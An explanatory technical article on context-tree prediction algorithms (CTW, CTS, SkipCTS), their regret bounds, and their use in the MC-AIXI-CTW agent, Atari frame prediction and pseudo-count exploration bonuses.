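# Skip Context Tree Switching and the exploration bonuses built on context-tree density models

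## Context tree weighting and its use in approximations of AIXI

In 2014, Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Erik Talvitie published Skip Context Tree Switching (SkipCTS), an algorithm that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. It descends from context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens introduced in 1995 for compressing data. Researchers have also used these predictors in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error. They used CTW to build a working approximation of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. Later they used a simplified relative of SkipCTS to estimate how familiar a situation is, and gave learning programs a bonus for reaching unfamiliar ones.

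### Log loss, regret and mixtures

A sequential predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol before the actual one is revealed. Its log loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the symbols that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a symbol given probability 1/2 adds one bit and a symbol given probability 1/8 adds three. A symbol given probability zero would make the loss infinite if it occurred, so a sensible predictor gives every symbol a nonzero probability. Log loss is also roughly the size of the file to which the predictor can compress the sequence. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) explain in *Context Tree Switching* that arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, turns any predictor into a compressor whose output exceeds the log loss by only about two bits.

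Some data are so noisy that every predictor does badly on them. The theory therefore works with regret, the extra log loss of a predictor compared with the best model in a stated class. There is a simple recipe for keeping regret low. Give each model $\rho$ in the class a prior weight $w(\rho)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and predict with the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\,\rho(x_{1:n}),$$

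where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ symbols. This is a Bayesian mixture. No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture gives the data at least $w(\rho)$ times the probability that any one model $\rho$ gives them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, the regret against $\rho$ is at most $-\log_2 w(\rho)$. Mixing two models with equal weights thus costs at most one bit more than using the better of the two, whether the sequence has ten symbols or ten billion. In use, the mixture averages the models' predictions for the next symbol, and the weights (now posterior weights) shift towards the models that have predicted well so far.

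A naive mixture has to update every model after every symbol, which takes too much computation when the class is large enough to be interesting. CTW avoids this for one very large class.

### Suffix trees and the CTW recursion

The class starts from a coin of unknown bias. Suppose a string of bits has shown $a$ zeros and $b$ ones. The Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator predicts

$$P(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

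The added half keeps a symbol's probability above zero before that symbol has appeared. The rule is a Bayesian mixture over all possible biases. On $n$ bits, its regret against the best fixed bias is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 1$, or about six bits when $n = 1000$.

In most data, the next symbol depends on earlier ones. A prediction suffix tree models this dependence by using the most recent symbols, called the context, to select a leaf, each of which has its own simple predictor. Suppose a tree has leaves for the contexts 1, 10 and 00. If the last bit was 1, the tree uses the predictor at that leaf, whatever came before. If the last bit was 0, the choice between the other two predictors depends on the bit before it. The tree can therefore use longer contexts only where they help. Statisticians call such models variable-length Markov chains and still write software for them, including the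 R package that Freguglia and Paulichen describe in *bacontrees* (2026).

Nobody knows in advance which tree suits the data, so CTW averages over all of them up to a chosen depth $D$. It keeps one full binary tree of that depth, with counts of zeros and ones at every node, and computes for each node $c$ a weighted probability of the bits that have followed context $c$:

$$P_c = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_c + \tfrac12\,P_{0c}\,P_{1c}.$$

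Here $\mathrm{KT}_c$ is the probability that a single KT estimator gives to those bits, and the contexts $0c$ and $1c$ reach one bit further into the past. Half of the weight goes to the hypothesis that the context is already long enough, and half to the hypothesis that the next older bit matters. Under the second hypothesis, that bit splits the data into two parts, whose probabilities are multiplied. At the maximum depth the context can't be extended, so $P_c$ is just $\mathrm{KT}_c$.

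The recursion can be calculated by hand for a short sequence. Let $D = 1$ and let the sequence be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, where the first bit serves only as context and the other four are to be predicted. The two possible trees are a bare root, which ignores context, and a split on the previous bit.

| Bit to predict | Previous bit | Root's KT probability | Split tree's KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
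| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Product | | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The mixture gives the four bits a probability of ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256. The split tree contributes 18/256 of this, so its posterior weight after four bits is 18/21 = 6/7. The split tree predicts that the next bit is a 1 with probability 5/6 and the root predicts it with probability 1/2, which gives a weighted average of 11/14. The mixture's log loss on the four bits is 3.61 bits, compared with 2.83 for the split tree alone, so the regret is 0.78 bits, within the guaranteed limit of one bit.

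The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth $D$. A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a bare root or a pair of trees of depth at most $D-1$, so the number of trees at each depth limit is one more than the square of the previous number: 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 for depths zero to five. The recursion covers all of them because each $P$ in the product $P_{0c}P_{1c}$ is already a sum over smaller trees, and multiplying out two sums yields one term for every pair. Multiplying out the factors of one half gives a tree $S$ the prior weight $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to describe its shape, so bigger trees start with less weight. A new bit changes the counts only at the $D+1$ nodes on the path that matches the current context, so the work per symbol grows in proportion to $D$.

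Adding the cost of the tree's shape to the cost of learning a bias at each leaf gives the theorem of Willems and his co-authors. Against any tree $S$ of depth at most $D$ with $|S|$ leaves and any fixed probabilities at those leaves, the regret of CTW on $n$ bits is at most

$$\Gamma(S) + |S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{n}{|S|} + 1\right)$$

once $n$ is at least $|S|$. For the three-leaf tree above, with $D = 3$ and 3,000 bits of data, this comes to about 23 bits. The bound needs no assumption about where the data came from.

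In the compression literature, a predictor is universal for a class of models if its regret per symbol against every member of the class goes to zero. Context tree weighting is universal in this sense for bounded-depth trees, but that class excludes some sequences that are simple to generate. For example, a program of a line or two can print a repeating sequence of a hundred zeros followed by a one. After ten zeros, a tree of depth ten makes the same prediction whether the one is due now or in ninety steps, so it continues to incur loss however long the sequence runs. The method also predicts less well when the source changes over time, or when irrelevant symbols separate a relevant symbol from the one being predicted. Context tree switching attempts to address the first of these two cases, and SkipCTS the second.

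Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, mixes over a much larger class, all computable hypotheses, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can carry out that mixture exactly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes CTW as an efficient approximation of it. The description fits CTW's form, since CTW is also a mixture biased towards simplicity, but CTW's guarantee covers only a tiny part of what Solomonoff's covers.

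### From prediction to action

An agent does more than predict. In each cycle it sends an action $a$ to its environment and gets back an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, a number it tries to accumulate. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is the agent that predicts with a version of Solomonoff's mixture and plans perfectly on the basis of those predictions. At time $t$, looking $m$ steps ahead, it picks

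$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, when run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each program is weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The bracketed term is the total reward of one possible future. The sums and maxima alternate because, at each later step, the agent will see what the environment returns before choosing its best action.

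AIXI's sum over programs is uncomputable, and the number of futures it must consider grows exponentially with $m$. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010; preprint 2009, journal version 2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced both the sum and the search over futures with approximations that can run on a workstation. The resulting agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

The approximation replaces AIXI's sum over programs with a modified version of CTW. The agent encodes its history, including its actions, as a string of bits, but it updates the KT counts only on the bits that came from the environment. Action bits serve only as context, so the model learns what follows an action without treating the agent's own choices as evidence about the world.

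The earlier, shorter paper *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used that version, action-conditional CTW. This version predicts all the bits of an observation and reward with a single tree, and the tree's context may not identify which bit is being predicted. The longer paper fixes this with a factored version, FAC-CTW. If an observation and reward together take $k$ bits, the agent keeps $k$ context trees, one for each bit position, and each tree after the first also conditions on the earlier bits of the same cycle. The product of the $k$ mixtures is again an exact Bayesian mixture, over every combination of $k$ trees. When the environment is stationary and depends only on a bounded stretch of history, and the trees are deep enough, the total squared error of the predictions grows only logarithmically with time.

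For exact planning the agent substitutes ρUCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that samples possible futures where AIXI would enumerate them. Each simulation starts from the present history and walks down a tree of imagined actions and outcomes. At a history $h$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the average total reward found so far, $T$ counts simulated visits, $m$ is the number of steps remaining, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried. CTW supplies the imagined observation and reward. On reaching new ground the simulation plays random moves up to the horizon, then passes the total reward back up the path. With unlimited simulations the estimates converge to the exact values for the given model.

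### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on mazes, simple games and a partially observable version of Pacman. The agent had to learn each domain from experience, without being given the rules. In each test, they let it gather experience, then turned exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. They also ran the same learned models with a cruder planner that tries each first action and follows it with random moves.

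| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Reward per cycle, ρUCT | Reward per cycle, cruder planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper for a certain win. Scissors does as well as any other move against random play and loses to rock a third of the time, so this strategy yields one net win every four rounds, or 0.25 per round, which is the agent's score. In Extended Tiger the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, then stand, then open the safer of two doors, and a planner that chooses the later steps at random never completes the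 sequence. Kuhn poker is a three-card game in which the agent can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against its opponent. The planners tied on this game, which suggests that learning the model was the hard part. The paper interprets several other ties in its results the same way.

The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, across the domains used to compare them. On Pacman it learned to avoid walls, seek food and flee ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

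Veness and colleagues name two limits of the agent, one in prediction and the other in exploration. The agent will fail in an environment that no modest suffix tree predicts well, and they thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

### Exploration in principle and in practice

In principle, MC-AIXI-CTW needs no special rule for exploring, because planning under a mixture of models already accounts for the value of information. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent thinks a second lever is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 0. With one pull left, the known lever is better, because the second has an expected reward of only 0.5. With two pulls left, pulling the known lever twice gives 1.2. Trying the second lever first gives a total of 2 if it's the good one, and 0.6 if it gives nothing and the agent goes back to the known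 lever, which averages 1.3. The agent therefore tries the second lever when it has a later pull in which to use what it learns. This requires the model to keep learning within the simulated future, and ρUCT does this by updating the context trees along each simulated path and undoing the updates afterwards.

The example also shows a weakness of this approach, which is that information has value only if the resulting reward arrives before the planning horizon. Veness and colleagues could plan only two steps ahead in Kuhn poker and four in the other two games in the table. They therefore made the agent take a random action at time $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, with both constants close to 1. In rock-paper-scissors they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.999 and $\gamma$ to 0.99999, so after 10,000 cycles the agent was still choosing at random about 90 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger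 the figure after 50,000 cycles was about 60 per cent. The scores are good evidence that CTW can learn these small worlds and that ρUCT can exploit what it has learned, but they provide hardly any evidence for Bayesian exploration, because so much of the data came from random moves.

More computing power would lengthen the horizon, but even an agent that plans perfectly may wrongly decide that a further experiment is not worthwhile. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter on the limits of such agents. When values range from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that its shortfall from the best achievable value will eventually stay below a fixed margin smaller than 1/4 in every computable environment.

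Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts its return for each available action instead of modeling the environment and planning. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next $H$ steps. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except for a fixed fraction of moves that it makes at random to explore. The computable version, AIQI-CTW, makes the prediction with CTW. It rounds returns to a small number of levels, writes them into the history as bits, and trains the context trees only on those bits. Because the return from a recent step depends on rewards that have not arrived yet, the agent inserts returns only at every $N$th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and keeps $N$ separate CTW models so that one of them is always ready to predict.

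Kim and Lee compared the two agents on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4×4 grid, with eight random seeds each. AIQI-CTW did better on all three for a given amount of computing time, though they report only learning curves, not a table of final scores. MC-AIXI-CTW had 200 simulations per decision in the two games and 40 in the grid, and it stopped after 10,000 cycles, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. The original experiments had used 5,000 simulations to play rock-paper-scissors well and millions of cycles to learn Kuhn poker. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result shows that dropping the search saves a great deal of time on small problems, but not which agent learns more from each interaction. Their proof that AIQI eventually comes close to optimal behaviour assumes that the predictor's class contains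 the true distribution of the agent's own returns, which a set of bounded-depth trees is not guaranteed to do.

An agent can instead act on a mixture by sampling from it. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) applied the half-and-half recursion to time. Either one predictor covers a whole stretch of data, or the stretch is split in the middle and the same choice applies to each half. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a policy for slot machines whose payout rates change without warning. At each step, its algorithm, ActivePTW, draws one hypothesis about when the current regime began and how well each arm pays, with probability equal to the hypothesis's posterior weight. It then plays the best arm under that hypothesis. ActivePTW does no planning, and its choices vary only because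 of its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

ActivePTW lost less reward than its rivals in most of the randomly changing tests. Another test was designed to make it fail. In that test, one arm pays out 20 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent. Halfway through, one of the other arms rises to 80 per cent while the original best arm stays at 20. An agent that has settled on the original best arm sees no change in its payouts, and plain ActivePTW did about as badly as a method that assumes payout rates never change. A variant that also makes some random pulls, less often the longer it estimates the current regime to be, did much better. Those random pulls brought no benefit in the ordinary tests, where every arm's payout rate changed at once.

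## Context tree switching and the extension that skips irrelevant context

CTW gradually concentrates its weight on the suffix tree that has predicted best since the start of the sequence. But the best tree often depends on how much data has arrived. A large tree divides the data among many leaves, so each leaf estimates its probabilities from fewer symbols. A small tree may therefore predict better early on and fall behind once the larger tree's leaves have enough data. Context tree switching (CTS), which Veness and colleagues presented at the Data Compression Conference in 2012, lets the favoured tree change as more data arrives.

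### Mixing over sequences of models

An ordinary mixture is slow to make this change because its posterior weights depend on total loss. Suppose a large tree falls 200 bits behind a small one over the first 2,000 symbols, then loses 0.05 bits less than the small one on every later symbol. The mixture mostly follows the small tree until their total losses are equal at symbol 6,000, although by then the large tree has been predicting better for 4,000 symbols.

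Switching mixes over sequences of models instead. One such sequence uses the small tree for 2,000 symbols and the large tree from then on. With $N$ models and $n$ symbols there are $N^n$ sequences. Under the prior, a sequence starts with any of the models with equal probability. At step $t$ it moves to a different model with probability $1/t$ and otherwise stays where it is. A sequence that never switches therefore has the prior weight

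$$\frac1N\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{1}{Nn},$$

and the regret against it is at most $\log_2 N+\log_2 n$ bits. With a constant switch rate, the cost of never switching would grow in proportion to $n$. Against a sequence with $m$ switches, the regret is at most $(m+1)(\log_2 N+\log_2 n)$. For the two trees above, with one switch and 6,000 symbols, the limit is 27 bits. The sequence that changes trees at the right moment has a loss 200 bits lower than either tree alone, so switching beats the ordinary mixture by at least 173 bits.

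The algorithm doesn't have to list the sequences. All those that use model A at the next step make the same prediction, so it stores only their combined weight. If models A and B gave the latest symbol probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the switch rate is $\alpha$, the update for A is

$$w_A \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_A\,p_A+\alpha\,w_B\,p_B,$$

with the mirror image for B. The work per symbol grows with the number of models. Paul Volf and Frans Willems had combined compressors by switching in 1998, but the work per symbol in their method grew with the length of the data.

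### Switching inside the context tree

CTS replaces CTW's fixed half-and-half average at each node with the switching update, which starts from the same equal weights. A node can then rely on its own KT estimator while data are scarce and on its children's predictions later. Because this happens at every node, the root averages over sequences of whole trees. The computation per symbol is still proportional to the maximum depth $D$.

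The $t$ in the switch rate counts all the symbols so far, including those that never reached the node. Veness and colleagues first tried the node's own count, but it performed poorly and they couldn't find a competitive bound for it. With the shared count, each new symbol reaches one node at each level of the tree, so over $n$ symbols the probabilities of not switching at any one level multiply to at least $1/n$. This adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits per level, and a tree of depth $d$ has $d+1$ levels. The regret bound for CTS against any fixed tree of depth $d$ is the CTW bound plus $(d+1)\log_2 n$ bits. For the three-leaf tree and 3,000 bits of the earlier example, the extra term raises the bound from about 23 bits to about 58.

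This bound compares CTS only with fixed trees, so it can't show that changing trees helps. The evidence for that comes from tests on the Calgary Corpus, a collection of text, source code and binary files that compression researchers have used as a benchmark since the late 1980s. With contexts of 48 bits and no other refinements, CTS compressed 14 of the 18 files better than CTW, by up to 7 per cent. It did worse on the other four, by 1.5 per cent at most.

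CTS can change which tree it favours, but it adapts slowly when the probabilities at a leaf drift, because its KT estimators weigh old and new symbols equally. In an enhanced version, Veness and colleagues multiplied the counts by 0.98 at every update so that older symbols have less weight. They left a version with guarantees for changing sources to future work.

### The cost of irrelevant context

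CTW and CTS take context variables in a fixed order, usually from the most recent backwards. To use an old variable, a tree must first split on every newer one. *Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) illustrates the problem with an alphabetical list of six-letter words written one after another. The best predictor of the next letter is the letter in the same position in the previous word, six symbols back. A suffix tree can use that letter only after splitting on the five letters in between.

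If $m$ binary variables are irrelevant, splitting on all of them can scatter the data over $2^m$ leaves, each with its own estimate of the same probability. Suppose the next bit depends only on the bit six places back, and that this earlier bit was 0 on 3,200 occasions. If the five bits in between divide those occasions evenly among 32 leaves, each leaf receives 100, and the KT bound on regret is $\tfrac12\log_2 100+1$, or 4.3 bits, per leaf and 138 bits in total. For a single estimator that received all 3,200, the bound would be about 7 bits. With ten irrelevant bits instead of five, the total rises to about 1,870 bits, more than half a bit per symbol.

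### How SkipCTS works

SkipCTS adds a wildcard, written ?, to the symbols that may appear in a context. For example, B?Y matches BAY, BOY and BUY. A context may contain at most $K$ unbroken runs of wildcards, of any length that fits within the maximum depth $D$. The context 0??1?0 has two runs, so it requires $K$ to be at least 2. With $K=0$, SkipCTS is the same as CTS.

Some of these contexts are redundant. If the oldest symbol is written on the left, ?010 and 010 match the same histories, because a wildcard in the oldest position matches any symbol. SkipCTS therefore keeps only contexts whose oldest position holds an actual symbol.

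A node in CTS has two options, and a node in SkipCTS may have many more:

- It can predict with its own base estimator, such as KT.
- It can split on the next older variable.
- If the context has used fewer than $K$ runs, it can skip one or more variables and split on the one after them.

The algorithm switches among these options with the same kind of update as CTS. Above the maximum depth, the base estimator starts with a weight of 1/2. If the context has already used all $K$ runs, the other half goes to splitting. Otherwise splitting gets 1/4, and each possible skip gets $1/(4r)$, where $r$ is the number of variables left before the maximum depth. At the root of a tree with $D=11$, there are ten possible skips, each with a weight of 1/44. The starting weights for all the options therefore add up to slightly less than 1, although Bellemare and colleagues state that they sum to 1. Dividing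 the quarter meant for skips by $r-1$ instead of $r$ would correct this wherever a skip is possible. Any nonnegative starting weights that sum to 1 are valid.

The price is computation. One history matches many contexts with wildcards, and SkipCTS has to update all of them after each symbol, which takes on the order of $D^{2K+1}$ operations. For $K=1$ the number of nodes is exactly

$$1+D+\frac{(D-1)D(D+1)}{6}.$$

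At $D=11$ this comes to 232, compared with 12 for CTS, and at $D=48$ it comes to 18,473, compared with 49. Bellemare and colleagues' reference code, *SkipCTS*, limits memory by storing the nodes in a hash table whose size the user sets.

Drawing a sample from the model takes much less computation than updating it, because a sample follows a single path down the tree. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that planning with SkipCTS would take little more computation than planning with CTS. This holds only if the agent leaves the model unchanged while it plans. MC-AIXI-CTW updates its trees during every simulated future, so with SkipCTS it would have to perform the full update each time.

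### The regret bound

Theorem 1 of the SkipCTS paper compares the algorithm with any single tree $S$ that uses at most $K$ skips per context and has the same base estimators at its leaves. The regret against that tree is at most

$$[\ell(S)+1]\log_2 n+\Gamma^K_D(S).$$

Here $\ell(S)$ is the largest number of non-wildcard symbols in any of the tree's contexts. The term $\Gamma^K_D(S)$ measures the tree's complexity by summing $-\log_2$ of the starting weight of every choice that defines the tree, so a choice with weight 1/4 contributes two bits. A comparison of SkipCTS with a tree whose leaf probabilities are known in advance must also include the regret of the base estimators.

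In the earlier example of the bit six places back, suppose that bit was 0 on 3,200 occasions and 1 on another 3,200, and let $D=11$ and $K=1$. A tree that skips five bits and splits on the sixth has two leaves. Its structure contributes 7.5 bits to the loss bound, switching adds 25.3, and the two KT estimators add 13.6, for a total of about 46. Without skips, the same predictions require a tree of depth six with 64 leaves, and the bound for CTS is about 492 bits. Both figures are upper bounds, so the actual losses may be smaller.

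SkipCTS has a weaker guarantee than CTS when skips don't help. In a tree without skips, each split has a starting weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2, which adds one bit per split to the bound. Raising $K$ from 1 to 2 adds no further bits for trees without skips, but it does for trees with one skip, because every split after the skip then also has a weight of 1/4. At $D=11$, this change also raises the number of nodes updated per symbol from 232 to 1,024.

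### Tests on the Calgary Corpus

Bellemare and colleagues compressed 14 files from the Calgary Corpus with $D=48$ and $K=1$. They also added skips to CTW's fixed weighting, a combination they call SkipCTW. The table gives the average number of bits per byte for six of the files.

| File | CTW | SkipCTW | CTS | SkipCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| geo (geophysical data) | 5.01 | 3.91 | 4.18 | 3.60 |
| obj1 (compiled program) | 4.63 | 4.57 | 3.66 | 3.40 |
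| obj2 (compiled program) | 3.19 | 2.96 | 2.36 | 2.19 |
| trans (terminal transcript) | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| book1 (novel) | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| news (newsgroup posts) | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Skipping helped most on geo, a file of fixed-width numbers, where the same position in the previous number is often informative. Results on the two compiled programs also improved, and these three files account for about four-fifths of SkipCTS's total gain over CTS. Results on ordinary text hardly changed, presumably because the most recent letters are usually the most informative.

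The table allows fair comparisons only between CTW and SkipCTW and between CTS and SkipCTS, not between CTW and CTS. Its CTW figures are those of the plain version in the 2012 paper by Veness and colleagues, but its CTS figures are not those of plain CTS. On geo, plain CTS needed 5.05 bits per byte in 2012, while the newer table gives 4.18, which is close to the enhanced version's result. Most of the apparent gain of CTS over CTW on that file therefore comes from refinements other than switching.

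Averaged over the 14 files, SkipCTS needed 2.10 bits per byte, and DEPLUMP, a strong compressor of the time, needed 2.12. SkipCTS was slightly but consistently worse on text and much better on binary data. The average counts each file equally regardless of size, so the result depends heavily on a few binary files.

### Estimating probabilities over a large alphabet

The other test was on images, where a symbol can take a very large number of values. The KT rule extends to larger alphabets by adding one half to the count of every possible symbol, but this wastes probability when few of them occur. Suppose 100 symbols from an alphabet of 256 contain only five distinct values. The rule then gives a total probability of 55 per cent to the 251 symbols that have never appeared.

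In *Sparse Sequential Dirichlet Coding*, Veness and Hutter (2012) measured the loss on artificial data from sources that used only ten of 256 symbols. To encode 100 symbols, the KT rule needed 492 bits on average, compared with 294 when it was given the ten symbols in advance. Their method, which reserves a separate probability for new symbols, needed 349 bits. It did slightly worse than KT when the source used 18 of 26 symbols.

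Hutter (2013), in *Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes*, refined this idea into the estimator that Bellemare and colleagues call SAD, for sparse adaptive Dirichlet. After $n$ symbols, one that has occurred $n_i$ times gets the probability $n_i/(n+\beta)$. The remaining $\beta/(n+\beta)$ is for symbols that have not occurred yet. If $m$ different symbols have appeared, Hutter recommends

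$$\beta=\frac{m}{2\ln\frac{n+1}{m}}.$$

If the first 100 symbols include five different ones, the estimator reserves 0.8 per cent of the probability for new symbols, rising to 98 per cent if all 100 are different. Symbols that never occur add nothing to the regret, but the estimator still needs bits to identify each new symbol when it first appears.

### Predicting Atari screens

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a platform that lets programs play Atari 2600 games. Bellemare and colleagues used it to test how well SkipCTS predicts the next screen. A screen has 160 × 210 pixels of seven bits each, far too many for a predictor to treat the whole image as one symbol, so they divided each screen into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and treated the contents of a block as a symbol, with SAD as the base estimator.

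The context for each block had 11 variables, made up of neighbouring blocks at earlier time steps and the latest action. Irrelevant variables are more harmful here than in binary data because one variable can split the data into many more than two parts. In Pong, for instance, the opponent's paddle moves vertically, so SkipCTS can ignore the blocks to either side and the player's action.

The researchers compared SkipCTS at $K=1$ with CTS, which is the $K=0$ case. For each game they ran 10 trials of 100,000 time steps with random actions, and measured the log loss over the last 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play. SkipCTS had a significantly lower loss in 54 of 55 games, although the description of the experiment gives the total as 54 games. The average improvement was 9.0 per cent and the median was 8.25 per cent. Results ranged from −2 per cent in Elevator Action, where the difference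 was not significant, to 36 per cent in Freeway. The program processed 136 frames per second, a little over twice the speed of the console.

Compared with $K=1$, setting $K=2$ improved predictions significantly in 18 games, with the largest gain, 21.7 per cent, in Time Pilot. Predictions became somewhat worse in games that didn't need a second skip, which is consistent with the larger structure term in the bound.

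A result this consistent is strong evidence that skipping helps when the context is a set of neighbouring image blocks with no natural order. It is weaker evidence of how useful the predictor would be to an agent, because the test covered only situations reached by random actions and no agent planned with the model. The experiment also compared SkipCTS only with CTS, not with other kinds of image predictor.

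### Other ways to choose the relevant variables

A SkipCTS tree can leave variables out, but it still takes the remaining ones from newest to oldest. *Context weighting for general finite context sources* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1996) extended CTW to several broader classes of model. Its class III algorithm averages over trees that may take the variables in any order, but its work per symbol grows as $2^D$. At $D=48$ that is about 280 trillion, compared with the 18,473 nodes that SkipCTS updates with one skip. For the 11 variables of the Atari test, $2^D$ is only 2,048, so class III might have been feasible there, but Bellemare and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

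The order matters when an older variable determines whether a newer one is relevant. Kim and Talata, in *Estimation of the Likelihood for Context Set Models*, give an example with four bits of memory. An ordinary suffix tree needs nine contexts to describe the source, and a tree with wildcards needs seven. Their model needs only five, because it can ignore the latest bit whenever the one before it is 1. They prove that an exact mixture over such models can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the data. This places the models between wildcard trees and class III in both flexibility and computation time.

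Reinforcement learning researchers had also built trees that choose their own variables, such as Andrew McCallum's U-Tree. Later learners by Michael Holmes and Charles Isbell, and by Talvitie, could also reorder variables or cut out parts of the history. These methods are more flexible than SkipCTS, but they have no regret guarantees and don't update incrementally with each symbol. Bayesian methods for learning decision trees usually allow variables in any order, but they have to approximate the average over trees, which SkipCTS computes exactly for its smaller class of trees.

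## How a density model becomes a count of familiarity

MC-AIXI-CTW gathered much of its experience through random moves. Random moves are enough in a small game, but they rarely reach a reward that depends on a long series of correct actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a chain of states that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action leads onwards and the others send the agent back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. The number of random attempts needed to find it grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With two actions and 20 states, about one attempt in a million succeeds.

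An agent can do much better if it seeks out the states it knows least about. In a small world it can keep a count $N(x,a)$ of the times it has taken action $a$ in state $x$. The typical error of an average over $N$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, and MBIE-EB, an algorithm that Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008, adds an exploration bonus of that form to the estimated reward. It assigns each state the value

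$$V(x)=\max_a\left[\hat R(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(x')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right].$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward so far, the expectation is over the next state $x'$, using observed transition frequencies, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus counts towards a state's value, the agent will cross familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. With high probability, MBIE-EB acts almost optimally on all but a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a kind of guarantee called PAC-MDP.

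Exact counts are of little use for video screens. Even a 42 × 42 image with eight grey levels has about $10^{1593}$ possible values, and an agent rarely sees the same one twice, so almost every count is zero, whether the screen differs slightly from a familiar scene or shows a new room for the first time. An estimator such as SAD doesn't solve this, because it reserves probability for new symbols regardless of how closely they resemble old ones. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) proposed replacing exact counts with pseudo-counts calculated from a density model.

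### The density model

A density model gives each possible state a probability based on the states seen so far, ignoring their order in time. The 2016 model first converts an Atari screen to grey, shrinks it to 42 × 42 pixels by averaging, and rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, or three bits. Each of the 1,764 pixel positions has its own CTS model, which predicts the grey level there from four neighbours: the pixel to the left and the three nearest pixels in the row above. The probability of the whole frame $x$ is the product

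$$\rho_n(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{1764}\mathrm{CTS}_i\big(x^i\mid\text{four neighbours of }x^i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of frames so far. Since CTS averages over contexts of different lengths, a prediction may depend on all four neighbours, some of them or none. A separate model at each position quickly learns the fixed background, but it must learn afresh what a moving object looks like in every place.

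The 2016 model estimates how common a frame is. Unlike the frame predictor that Bellemare and colleagues tested in 2014, it doesn't use blocks, earlier frames or the latest action, so it gives a ball the same probability whether the ball is moving left or right.

The density model also appears to have no skips. Bellemare and colleagues call it a CTS model and mention no wildcards, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) identifies the predictor at each pixel as the CTS algorithm of 2012. The SkipCTS repository contains the original program, which has a setting for the number of skips, and Python code, which the repository's tutorial, *Sequential Prediction with Context Tree Switching*, describes as an implementation of CTS for alphabets of any size.

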